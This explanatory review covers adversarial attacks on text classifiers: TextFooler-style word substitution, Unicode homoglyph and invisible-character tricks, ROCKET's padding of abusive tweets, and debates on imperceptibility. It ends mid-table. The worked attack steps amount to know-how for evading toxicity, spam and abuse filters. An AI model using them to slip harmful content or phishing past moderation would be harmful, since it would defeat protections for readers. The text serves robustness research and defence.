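# Attack success and human imperceptibility in adversarial text for neural classifiers

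## How a text classifier is attacked and how success is counted

An adversarial text is a text altered to make a neural classifier mislabel it, although the classifier labelled the original correctly. The alterations are usually small, such as a synonym or two, a misspelling or an extra space. Researchers call the procedures that find these alterations adversarial attacks, and the model under attack the target classifier. Such classifiers filter spam and screen comments for abuse, so an easy way to evade them has practical value. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) reports that extra full stops and spaces were enough to lower the toxicity scores from Perspective, Google's service for rating comments.

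Interest in adversarial attacks began with images. In 2013, researchers showed that tiny changes to pixels could make a neural network mislabel a picture. Jia and Liang were the first to apply the idea to neural networks that process text, in 2017, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019).

An attack aims to make the classifier err as often as possible without people noticing anything, and these two aims often conflict. Success at the first is measured by counting the classifier's errors, and that count depends heavily on the rules of the test.

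### The classifier and the usual test texts

A neural text classifier turns a text into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(c) = exp(l_c) / Σ exp(l_i)

Here l_c is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. A change to the text can shift the probabilities considerably before the label changes, and most attacks use those shifts as a guide.

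Most of the classic experiments target BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Google trained it to predict hidden words in large amounts of text, and researchers then fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on labelled examples of one task. The common version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards.

Papers often use four labelled English datasets. MR, which some papers call Rotten Tomatoes, contains single sentences from film reviews, about 20 words long, labelled positive or negative. IMDB uses the same two labels for whole film reviews, which average 215 words. Yelp contains customers' reviews of businesses, about 152 words each, with one or two stars counted as negative and four or five as positive. AG News contains news items of about 43 words, each with a title and a short description, labelled as world, sports, business, or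 science and technology.

### Why no change to a text is invisible

In the best-known image example, a classifier recognises a pig, but after a small amount of calculated noise is added, it labels the picture an airliner with great confidence. The two pictures look identical to a person. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* points out that text has no equivalent, because two texts that nobody can tell apart are the same text. TextAttack is a widely used software library for running these attacks.

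Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change them as slightly as pixels. An attacker can make a pixel one part in 255 brighter, but must replace or misspell the word "good" to change it, and readers can see either change. Zhang and colleagues add that a small edit can also change what the text says. Deleting one "not" reverses a review, whereas altering a single pixel does not turn a cat into another animal.

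Researchers have therefore put similarity in the place of invisibility. In the formulation of Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, an altered text X′ counts as a valid adversarial text for an original X if

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X, X′) ≥ ε

where F gives the classifier's label, Sim is some automatic measure of similarity between 0 and 1, and ε is a minimum that the attacker chooses. Jin and colleagues also list what the formula is supposed to stand in for: people should still give the text the same label, find the same meaning in it, and find it natural to read. Nothing in the formula guarantees any of this.

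*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example of an adversarial attack on a text classifier. A BERT classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% probability. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", the classifier rated the sentence as negative with a probability that rounded to 100%.

### The parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues break every attack into four interchangeable components. The first is the goal, which in most of this literature is to make the classifier output any wrong label. Attacks differ in the other three. A replacement pool, such as a thesaurus or a language model, supplies candidates to replace the word or character at a given position. Constraints reject some of the candidates or altered texts. A search method chooses which positions to change and which of the remaining candidates to use.

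*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (Raina and Gales, 2023) distinguishes between constraints that apply at two stages of an attack. Some apply before any replacement, such as a ban on changing words like "the" and "of". Others reject the finished text if its distance from the original is too large.

An attack needs a search method because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with the text's length. If a text has W words and the pool has T candidates for each, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. For a 20-word sentence from MR with 50 candidates per word, that is about 10^34.

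In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) complained that new papers often changed the search method along with the pool of replacement words or the constraints, then credited the search with the improvement. To separate these effects, they first held the pool and constraints fixed and tested ten variants of search against a BERT classifier on Yelp reviews. Success rates ranged from 29.9% to 47.2%. They then held the search fixed, changed part of the constraints, and replaced a pool based on word vectors, which place words of similar meaning close together, with one based on HowNet, a hand-built database of word meanings. The same search went from 33.7% to 91.9%. A high success rate may therefore depend more on what the attacker was allowed to write than on how well the attacker searched.

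### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the target classifier. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model and can compute gradients, which indicate directly how each part of the input influences the output. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only query the model, which means sending it a text and reading the output.

Black-box attacks come in two kinds. In score-based attacks, the attacker sees the class probabilities after each query and can tell whether a change helped even a little. In label-only attacks, also called hard-label attacks, the attacker sees only the winning class, so a change that lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.55 looks the same as one that does nothing. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls the label-only setting the most restrictive and realistic.

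Many label-only attacks get around this by starting with a heavily altered text that already gets the wrong label, then undoing or softening changes for as long as the label stays wrong. Liang and colleagues criticise this approach as wasteful. Their attack instead blanks out random words in the original text to look for a small group of words whose presence almost guarantees the original label, then replaces words in that group.

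### The standard greedy attack, step by step

The most common search method in the score-based setting is greedy search by word importance. TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, is the usual reference version. An invented review of eight words, with invented probabilities, shows how it runs:

*The plot drags, yet the acting is superb.*

Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.90 to the label "positive" for a text containing the word "superb". The attacker first deletes each word in turn, queries the classifier with the remaining text, and records how far the probability of "positive" drops. This drop is the word's importance. If the deletion flips the label, the importance also includes the increase in the new label's probability, which ranks such words higher. Deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.35 and raises that of "negative" from 0.10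 to 0.65, so the importance of "superb" is (0.90 − 0.35) + (0.65 − 0.10) = 1.10.

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.35 | 1.10 |
| yet | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| acting | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| plot | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| the, the, is | 0.90 each | 0.00 |
| drags | 0.96 | −0.06 |

TextFooler then removes function words, here "the", "yet" and "is", from the ranking because replacing them tends to break the grammar. The remaining words, in order, are "superb", "acting", "plot" and "drags".

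The attacker first tries to replace "superb". The candidates are "excellent", "terrific", "magnificent" and "superbly", but a replacement must be the same part of speech, so "superbly" is excluded. The attacker queries the classifier with each of the other three in place, and the scores for the original label are 0.88, 0.71 and 0.84. None of them flips the label, so the attacker keeps "terrific", which gives the lowest score, and moves on to "acting".

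With "terrific" already in the sentence, "performance" gives 0.64, "performing" 0.45 and "playing" 0.41. The last two fall below one half and turn the label to negative. When several candidates succeed, TextFooler takes the one whose sentence scores as most similar to the original. Say that this is "performing". The attack stops with:

*The plot drags, yet the performing is terrific.*

The attack used 15 queries: one for the original, eight for the deletions and six for candidates. It changed two of the eight words, a modification rate of 25%. It counts as a full success, although few people would write "the performing is terrific".

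The real TextFooler follows the same procedure with up to 50 candidates per word. It is fast because it never returns to a word it has already handled, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text. If a greedy search reconsiders every word after each change, the number grows with the square of the length. In the Yelp test of Yoo and colleagues, with replacement words drawn from word vectors, the fast version succeeded on 33.7% of texts and used 189 queries per success, while the slow version succeeded on 39.5% and used 810. Particle swarm optimisation, which improves a population of altered texts in parallel, had the highest success rate, 47.2%, but used more than 20,000 queries per success.

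### The success rate and its denominator

The attack success rate is

number of texts the attack fools / number of texts the classifier labelled correctly before the attack

Texts that the classifier already got wrong stay out of it, because there is nothing left to attack. TextAttack's documentation works through a small case, an attack on 200 film-review sentences. The classifier got 157 right, an accuracy of 78.5%. The attack fooled it on 128 of those, so the success rate is 128/157, or 81.5%. On the remaining 29 the classifier held out. Many papers report this last figure as a share of all texts and call it accuracy under attack, or after-attack accuracy: 29/200, or 14.5%. The two measures convert into each other:

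accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − success rate)

Jin and colleagues give accuracies only. For their 2019 attack on BERT, the formula yields the success rates in the fourth column.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
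| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |

Papers define the success rate differently. *TextDecepter* (2020), which describes a label-only attack, defines it as original accuracy minus accuracy under attack. In the TextAttack case that would give 64%, where the usual formula gives 81.5%. The difference also depends on how accurate the classifier was to begin with. An attack that lowers one classifier's accuracy from 60% to zero and another's from 95% to 35% scores 60% on both, although it fooled the first on every text it had classified correctly and the second on under two thirds of them. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) restricts the denominator to correctly classified texts for this reason. *BufferSearch* (2023) reports only the number of successful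 attacks in its tests with limited queries, which readers cannot turn into a rate without the number of texts attacked.

### What moves the rate

Even with an agreed formula, the success rate depends heavily on the rules of the test. Suppose a classifier labels ten 20-word reviews correctly, and an attack without limits then fools it on eight of them, for a success rate of 80%. These eight successes require changing 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 words. Capping the modification rate at 10% allows only two changes per review, which lowers the success rate to 40%. If the same eight successes took 35, 50, 60, 80, 95, 130, 170 and 240 queries, a limit of 75 queries with no cap on changes would lower the rate to 30%. The choice of reviews also matters, since a researcher who happened to test only five of the eight reviews that can be attacked successfully would report 100% without limits.

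A cap on the percentage of words an attack may change allows more changes in longer texts. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) noted in *Searching for an Effective Defender* that most attacks of the time had no cap and sometimes changed every word in a sentence. In their own tests, they allowed changes to 30% of the words in AG News and 10% in IMDB. TextFooler still had a higher success rate on IMDB, at 88.8% against 79.6%. By their count, an IMDB review averages 208 words and an AG News item 44, so the caps permit about 20 changes in a review and 13 in a news item.

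Query limits explain much of the gap between the old figures and some recent ones. In a 2026 test, Liang and colleagues gave eight label-only attacks 100 queries per text. The highest success rate against BERT was 47.5% on MR and 9.7% on Yelp, where TextFooler had exceeded 90%. BERT itself had not become more robust. TextFooler saw the model's probabilities and used an average of 827 queries per Yelp review. Its deletion step alone would take about 150 queries, more than the 2026 test allowed in total. The best attack in that test succeeded 32.1% of the time on MR and 3.9% on Yelp against a newer model, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. This suggests that Qwen2.5 is somewhat more resistant than BERT under identical rules, but its results are not comparable with the 2019 figures.

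A limit can also change which attack comes out on top. Yoo and colleagues found that on Yelp and MR the attacks with a word ranking led at small budgets, and that the slower greedy and beam searches overtook them once more queries were available. (Beam search keeps several partly altered texts in play at each step where greedy search keeps one.)

An attack's measured success rate also depends on which texts are chosen. Raina and Gales measured the smallest change needed to fool a classifier on each text. Some texts were easy to attack on several models, and others were hard to attack on all of them. However, which texts were easy largely differed from one attack to another, so a sample that is easy for one attack may be hard for another. With 157 attacked texts, as in the TextAttack example, random sampling alone gives a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Many papers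 attack around 1,000 texts, which reduces the margin to two or three points.

### When the probabilities mislead the search

A low success rate can also mean that adversarial texts exist and the search failed to find them. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed how easily this happens. A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match its record: among all the labels it gives with 80% probability, about 80% are right. Anyone who runs a classifier can spoil its calibration without touching a single label, by dividing all logits by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

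P(c; T) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T)

A T far below 1 pushes the probability of the top class towards 1 but doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so every text keeps its predicted label.

In the invented review, setting T = 0.05 changes the original 0.90 to a value that differs from 1 only in the twentieth decimal place. The version with "terrific" goes from 0.71 to 0.99999998. Both round to exactly 1 in the single-precision arithmetic common in neural networks. A greedy search therefore detects no benefit from replacing "superb" with "terrific", so it keeps "superb" and moves on to "acting". If no single replacement flips the label, the attack reports failure, even though the classifier would still mislabel "The plot drags, yet the performing is terrific".

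Raina and colleagues ran the experiment on DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, with the MR sentences. TextFooler reduced the model's accuracy from 89.0% to 17.8%. After they made the model overconfident, its accuracy under attack was 54.4% and the attack's success rate fell from 80% to 39%, so the model appeared more robust. Then, acting as the attacker, they fitted a new temperature on labelled texts to restore sensible probabilities, searched for adversarial texts on this corrected copy, and tested those texts on the overconfident original. Accuracy under attack returned to 17.8%. They also found that TextFooler's word rankings from the normal and overconfident models had an average rank correlation of only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

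The same overconfidence can arise unintentionally. Raina and colleagues traced it to the rescaling of gradients in some training methods meant to make classifiers robust. One such method appeared to keep accuracy under TextFooler at 56.5%, but this fell to 18.4% after recalibration. They recommend a temperature correction in every test of robustness.

Li and colleagues had found a related problem three years earlier in defences that classify many slightly altered copies of a text and combine the results. One such defence, SAFER, kept an accuracy of 31.8% under TextFooler on AG News when it averaged the copies' logits and 78.6% when it counted their votes. The copies nearly always voted alike, so the vote shares were close to 0 or 1 and gave a score-based attacker little more information than the label alone. Li and colleagues advise researchers to average the logits when they want to show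 that a defence works.

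## What it means for a change to go unnoticed

Papers usually call a change imperceptible if people don't notice it, which is the second aim of an attack. But Morris (2020) observed in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* that researchers had not agreed on what "imperceptible" means for text.

### The components of imperceptibility

Imperceptibility covers at least six properties, and a text can lack one of them while keeping most or all of the others. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) illustrates four of them with altered versions of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" The last column below gives the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the original line into the altered one.

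| Altered line | What it fails | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | Meaning preservation | 4 |
| Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | Grammaticality | 1 |
| Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | Closeness in spelling | 9 |
| Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | Suspicion | 10 |

To preserve meaning, a change must leave a text that people who see both versions agree says the same thing as the original. The "winter's day" line fails this test, although it is grammatical and would pass for Shakespeare with anyone who does not know the poem. To preserve grammaticality, the change must introduce no errors. "Shall I compares thee" contains one, but its meaning is still clear. To stay close in spelling, the change must alter few characters. The third line does badly by that standard, yet most people could still read it aloud correctly.

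A change arouses suspicion when a reader judges that a computer has altered the text. The "gonna" line keeps the meaning and the grammar, but "gonna" was first recorded in 1806, long after Shakespeare's death. Suspicion also depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues point out that a sentence may look normal in a small child's homework and strange in an academic paper.

The distances match a reader's judgement poorly. A limit of five characters would allow the line that changes summer to winter and the line with the grammatical error. It would reject "gonna", which is one character further from the original than the garbled line.

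Validity means that people give the altered text the same label as the original. It is easy to confuse with meaning preservation, but a change can have one without the other. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. A classifier that separates British from American spelling would be a clearer example, because changing "colour" to "color" affects only the correct label. Conversely, replacing "acting" with "music" in "The plot drags, yet the acting is superb" changes the claim but leaves the sentence just as positive.

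Word detectability is the share of altered words that readers can point out. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) discuss a film review that begins "graced with the kind of social texture". One attack changed "graced" to "gaced". Anyone can spot that change, but many readers would take it for a human typo rather than a computer's edit. TextFooler's version begins "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which looks much more suspicious. Tonni and colleagues therefore treat suspicion as a matter of degree.

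Of these properties, only closeness in spelling depends directly on how much an attack changes. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents GAversary, an attack that improves its altered texts over many generations. Against one classifier of news items, it changed about twice as many words as an older attack, BAE, but the paper describes its changes as typically subtler, an impression based on printed examples rather than a measurement. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note a similar mismatch in images, where people hardly notice if a picture shifts sideways by one pixel, although the change is large by the usual measures.

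### Visual and semantic imperceptibility

A change is visually imperceptible if a reader cannot see any difference on the page. It is semantically imperceptible if the reader takes the same meaning from the text, even if the words look different. According to Raina and Gales, early attacks on text limited the visible difference, for instance the number of edited characters, while later ones try to limit the change in meaning. In both cases researchers rely on automatic measures instead of human judgments, because asking people about every altered text would be slow and expensive.

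Most changes to a text are visible, but the way computers store characters makes some invisible. A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers, and a font turns these numbers into shapes on a screen. Nearly all systems take the numbers from the Unicode standard. Some pairs of Unicode characters have the same shape, and some characters have no shape at all. Swapping one character for its lookalike, or inserting one with no shape, can therefore change the numbers a classifier works from without changing the shapes people read.

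Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, exploit this difference in four ways:

- **Invisible characters.** The attacker inserts a character such as the zero-width space, which takes up no room on the screen. Inside a word, it can make the model process the word as several shorter pieces.
- **Look-alikes, or homoglyphs.** The attacker replaces a letter with one of the same shape from another alphabet, such as the Latin "A" with the Cyrillic "А". The model then gets a rare word or one that it doesn't know.
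- **Reorderings.** Unicode has control characters for mixing scripts that run left to right with scripts that run right to left. With these, an attacker can store letters in a scrambled order and still have them appear in the right one.
- **Deletions.** The attacker adds a letter followed by a backspace. The screen shows neither, but the model processes both.

Boucher and colleagues tested these changes on five open-source and three commercial models, using tasks that included translation and detecting abusive comments. All eight models were vulnerable. A single change could significantly reduce a model's performance, and three were enough to make most of them useless. The models date from 2021 or earlier, so we can't infer from these results how current systems would perform.

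Even these changes are not invisible everywhere. A font's designer may print a code where others print nothing, and a font that lacks a rare character usually shows a box or a question mark. Boucher and colleagues therefore defined visibility relative to one font, GNU Unifont. With deletions, most programs also drop the deleted letters when someone copies the text, so the attacker has to send the raw characters directly to the model.

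A program that compares character codes immediately detects all of this, including a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word. The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of characters that people are likely to confuse. Boucher and colleagues used one of these lists to choose their look-alikes, and a defender can use the same list to turn them back into ordinary letters before the text reaches the classifier.

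Look-alike characters can also be useful when people notice them. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes how to put them into exam questions so that chatbots misread the questions but students do not. Popular chatbots recognise many look-alikes and silently correct them, so the method is to ask the chatbots about each candidate and keep one that they fail to recognise but that people can read easily. One substitute for the digit 7 looks quite different from a normal 7. Students may well notice it, but this does no harm because they can still read it.

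Synonym substitutions, by contrast, can pass automated checks but look odd to a human reader. Morris and colleagues report that TextFooler changed the review "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which flipped BERT's label from positive to negative. The new phrase has only ordinary characters and dictionary words, and its grammar is as good as before. A program that checks character codes, spelling and grammar would not flag it, but hardly any reviewer would write it.

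### How the answer depends on the observer

A reader who sees the original and altered texts side by side will spot almost any replaced word, while one who sees only the altered text has to judge whether it sounds right. Readers need both versions to judge whether the meaning is preserved, but they need only the altered one to label the text or say whether it seems suspicious.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, used this distinction when they surveyed 378 readers. On grammaticality, they asked whether a text contained errors, which readers judged from one version, and whether the attack had introduced them, which readers judged from both. On meaning, they asked first whether the altered text was clear and later whether it still said what the original had said. The answers can differ when the original is badly written, because the altered version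 may be full of errors that the attack did not cause.

The recipient of a phishing email, which poses as a message from a trusted sender to get passwords or money, normally has no original to compare it with. The relevant measure is therefore whether the email makes the recipient suspicious. A side-by-side comparison with the original is too strict a test for this case, but it can also be too lenient. A reader who sees the original may recognise "the performing" as a stand-in for "the acting" and accept that the meaning is the same, while someone without it would only find the phrase strange.

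Gilmer and colleagues point out that whether people can tell two inputs apart also depends on how long they have to decide and whether they are looking for differences. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on language models that review scientific papers, asked readers to mark the paragraph that most clearly showed an attack. The readers knew that the article had been altered, but synonym replacements were still hard to find. However, a scientific article has far more text in which to hide a strange word than a 20-word film review does.

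When the observer is a program, whether it notices a change depends on what it measures. A program that compares the two texts character by character finds every change, but one that scores how similar their meanings are may accept a change that any reader would reject. In an example from Morris, an attack altered "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The Universal Sentence Encoder, a widely used similarity model, gave the pair a score of 0.93, high enough to count as the same meaning. The target classifier had to judge whether the statement followed from a description of two bearded men sitting side by side. The classifier correctly changed its answer from yes to no, but the usual procedure would still have recorded a successful attack.

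A program can also look for signs of an attack in the altered text alone. In *Identifying Adversarial Sentences by Analyzing Text Complexity*, Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2019) trained a program that used coherence, fluency and word choice to tell adversarial sentences from originals with 82% accuracy. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested an existing defence that looks for words much rarer than their likely originals. On a set of tweets, it flagged 86% of TextFooler's texts but only between 1% and 12% of those from DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, although a human reader would probably notice the misspellings before TextFooler's changes. The defence was also unreliable, flagging only 8% of TextFooler's texts on a set of product reviews.

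### Whether an attack has to be imperceptible

Many papers treat imperceptibility as part of the definition of an adversarial text. Raina and Gales, for instance, call it necessary. Dyrmishi and colleagues are among the few who argue for it. Their argument concerns harmful texts such as false news, phishing emails and hate speech, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. These texts do their harm through the people who read them, so getting past a classifier is only half the job.
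2. An altered text that no longer conveys its message has no effect on those people. Hate speech that nobody perceives as hateful has failed.
3. Readers who suspect that a computer produced or altered a text will not believe it or act on it.
4. A text that loses its message or arouses suspicion is therefore not a relevant threat, even if the classifier mislabels it.

One cited example is a false news story that escaped a detector after an attack replaced the surname following "Donald" with "Hobo". No reader would have taken the result for news. If the argument works, it supports requiring validity and a lack of suspicion, but it gives no reason to require that the altered text resemble an original the reader will never see.

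Five years earlier, Gilmer and colleagues had looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack and could attack successfully only if people could not tell the altered input from the original. They found no convincing example. They wrote mostly about images, but several of their cases apply to text.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" sorts attackers by how much freedom they have. Under the strictest rule, the attacker is given a random input and may not make any change that a person could detect. A looser rule allows visible changes as long as the content survives. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture to escape copyright detection, because viewers will tolerate the cropping to watch the fight. Other attackers need an input that merely looks genuine, such as a disguise that deceives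 both a face-recognition camera and the guards nearby. Spammers have to deliver an advertisement but can write the email from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face has none of these restrictions.

Subtlety can still help, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge, because a subtle attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone discovers it. But attackers who cannot manage it can try other things, such as starting from a different text. They may also have a much simpler attack available, such as knocking over a stop sign to make self-driving cars miss it.

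Suspicion defeats an attack only when the attacker needs to deceive the reader. The boxing match is therefore a counterexample to the third premise, if that premise is meant to hold for all readers, because the viewers know that someone has tampered with the video and don't care. Morris and colleagues make the same point about people who download pirated PDFs.

Chen and colleagues applied this reasoning to text. In their view, a person posting an insult wants it to get past the filter and be understood, and it doesn't matter if readers notice odd spelling. They ranked success rate, validity and a low number of queries above small changes and good grammar. In the Chinese-language social media posts they collected, people substituted characters and added irrelevant words, as this view predicts.

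To imitate such users, Chen and colleagues wrote an attack called ROCKET. It inserts spaces, swaps or deletes letters, and adds harmless words that the classifier associates with the desired label. To abusive tweets, it added the word "peace" 180 times. The altered tweets had an average Levenshtein distance of 1,083 from the originals, about 1,080 of which came from the added words and their spaces. They nevertheless scored as more fluent than the originals when measured with a language model. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because such models were trained on a lot of informal writing, but the repetition alone could explain it, since a word that has just appeared a hundred times is easy to predict.

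ROCKET fooled BERT on 72% of the tweets, using fewer than 19 queries on average. Human judges then rated how well altered texts preserved the harmful content, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). On abusive messages, ROCKET scored 1.98 despite being a crude attack. TextFooler scored 0.87 and BERT-Attack, which takes its replacement words from BERT, scored 0.35, even though both have rules to keep the meaning intact. These ratings are strong evidence that an attacker can get a message across without hiding the alteration. They are weaker evidence about whether readers would trust the message, because the judges did not have to decide whether to click a link or believe a claim. ROCKET also did poorly against spam filters, succeeding on only 1.1% of emails in one dataset and 6.5% in another.

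Tonni and colleagues reply with cases where readers must trust the text. A fake product review has to get past the site's filter and then persuade shoppers, who will ignore it if it looks computer-generated. A phishing email has to get past the spam filter and then convince its recipient, and standard security training teaches people to look for errors and clumsy writing. In a 2025 blog post, *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, Dyrmishi adds that a false headline that "feels off" will put readers on their guard even if the detector misses it. Chen and colleagues had already conceded that spam and false news get a better response when they are fluent, and they would sacrifice fluency only where it conflicts with the primary aims.

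The two sides therefore disagree less about phishing than about which cases should set the field's standard. A single rule would be wrong for some adversarial texts, because they succeed in different ways. An insult works if its target understands it, and a pirated document works if its readers can use it. The argument of Dyrmishi and colleagues holds for phishing and false news, which fail if the reader becomes suspicious.

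Researchers also use adversarial texts for purposes that involve no attacker. A forum post, *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, separates the scientific question of why models make these errors from the practical danger. Small changes are useful for studying the scientific question even when nothing needs to be hidden. Gilmer and colleagues explain that if a change is small enough, researchers can assume the correct label has stayed the same and need not ask anyone to label the new input. This assumption is less safe in text, where one "not" can reverse the label.

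Training a classifier on altered texts is another such purpose, and the advice on it conflicts. Zhang and colleagues accepted visible errors only in texts meant to make a model more robust and wanted practical attacks to be free of them. Chen and colleagues recommend small, high-quality changes for training data but accept clumsy ones in practical attacks.

Recent papers set different standards for an unnoticed change. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written text, requires altered texts to read well so that people are unlikely to notice the attack. The 2026 paper on exam questions requires only that students can read the questions.

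Language models have since made it easier to avoid suspicion. Dyrmishi notes that the survey predates the recent surge in models that write fluent, convincing text. The blog post contrasts "You have win the lottery", which would put most people off, with a correct version of the same message. An attacker can now have a model write the correct version and ask for a new one whenever the filter blocks it. The email still has to look genuine to its recipient, but there is no original for it to resemble.

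## Where replacement words come from

An attack that edits an existing text can only use replacements from its candidate pool. The search method keeps whichever candidate brings the classifier closest to an error, so it may well choose an odd word that passes the constraints over a more fitting one. Most attacks get their candidates from word vectors, the thesaurus WordNet, the HowNet database, masked language models such as BERT, or edits to single characters. Since 2023, some have used large language models to generate candidates.

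### Word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents a word. GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, derives them from large amounts of text, so that words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two word vectors point in the same direction. To get candidate replacements for a word, the attacker takes the k words whose vectors are closest to that word's vector.

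Word vectors can place antonyms close together, because people write "good" and "bad" in much the same sentences. Counter-fitting adjusts the finished vectors to pull known synonyms together and push known antonyms apart. TextFooler takes a word's 50 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted space and discards those with a cosine similarity below 0.5. A 2018 attack that searches with a genetic algorithm takes only eight neighbours.

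Counter-fitting separates opposites well, but each word still has a single vector for all its meanings. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) lists the 30 nearest neighbours of "private". They include "personal", "confidential" and "soldier", and an attacker gets the same list whether the text is about a private company or an army private. Some words also have neighbours that are barely related to them, such as "computers" for "team", and a few neighbours are not English.

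### WordNet and the wrong sense

WordNet is a hand-built database of English that divides words into senses and lists the synonyms of each sense separately. Attacks usually take the synonyms of every sense, though they could identify the word's sense in the sentence and take only the synonyms for that sense.

Chiang and Lee give the example "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and the only other word WordNet lists for that sense is "commend". A second sense, to push for something, has the synonyms "urge" and "advocate". An attack that draws synonyms from both senses has three candidates, two of them wrong, and may produce "I highly urge it".

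PWWS, the best-known attack based on WordNet, replaces words with their WordNet synonyms and has no constraint on meaning. It changed the headline "Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" to "Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". Each replacement is a synonym of the original word in some sense: a win can be a profit, to grant a point is to yield it, and a bailiwick is a field of study.

In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) got only about three replacement candidates per word from WordNet. It has no synonyms for many words, including "pie" and most names.

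### HowNet and shared units of meaning

HowNet labels over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, which are meant to be the smallest units of meaning. Each sense of a word has its own set of sememes. Zang and colleagues let one word replace another if at least one sense of each has exactly the same sememes. They replace only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, require the same part of speech, and inflect the new word to match the old one.

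HowNet yields far more candidates than word vectors with a language-model filter. For "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish", HowNet gave 63, including "cake", "pizza", "cheese", "ham" and "popcorn". The filtered word vectors gave six, including "tart" and "cheesecake" but also "shoemaker".

Zang and colleagues consider many of the 63 replacements appropriate. Nearly all are foods and fit the grammar, but ham and pie are different foods. HowNet has so few labels for so many words that it often gives things in one category the same description, so its typical error is to replace a thing with a different thing of the same kind. The rule also accepts a match on any sense, so it can pick the wrong sense, as a thesaurus can. *Expanding Scope*, a 2023 study of attacks on Chinese classifiers, is more selective and takes only the five words that HowNet rates as most similar.

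### Masked language models

BERT learned language by filling gaps in text, so an attacker can use it to suggest replacement words. The attacker hides one word, BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap, and the most probable ones become the candidates. BERT-Attack takes the top 48. CLARE, another such attack, takes every word with a probability above 0.5%, about 42 on average.

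Because the model uses the rest of the sentence, its candidates tend to fit the grammar better than those from a fixed list, but they may not keep the missing word's meaning. Suppose an attacker hides "good" in the restaurant review "The food was good". The model's input is then "The food was ___", where "bad", "cold" and "free" fit as well as "good". More context would help, since "The food was ___ and we will be back" makes praise more likely.

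In a sentiment task, replacing "good" with "bad" can inflate the success rate because it also changes the correct label. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that handle both images and text, uses counter-fitted vectors to avoid such replacements. It uses BERT only for words that have no counter-fitted vector.

Attackers can also leave the original word in place and have the model predict words for that position, which Chiang and Lee call reconstruction. Because the model's input includes the original word, the candidates should be closer to it in meaning.

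### The word "sets" in three pools

One AG News item has the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". Chiang and Lee list 30 candidates to replace "sets" from each of three pools. The table groups some of them by whether they would make sense in the headline.

| Pool | Would make sense | Would not |
|---|---|---|
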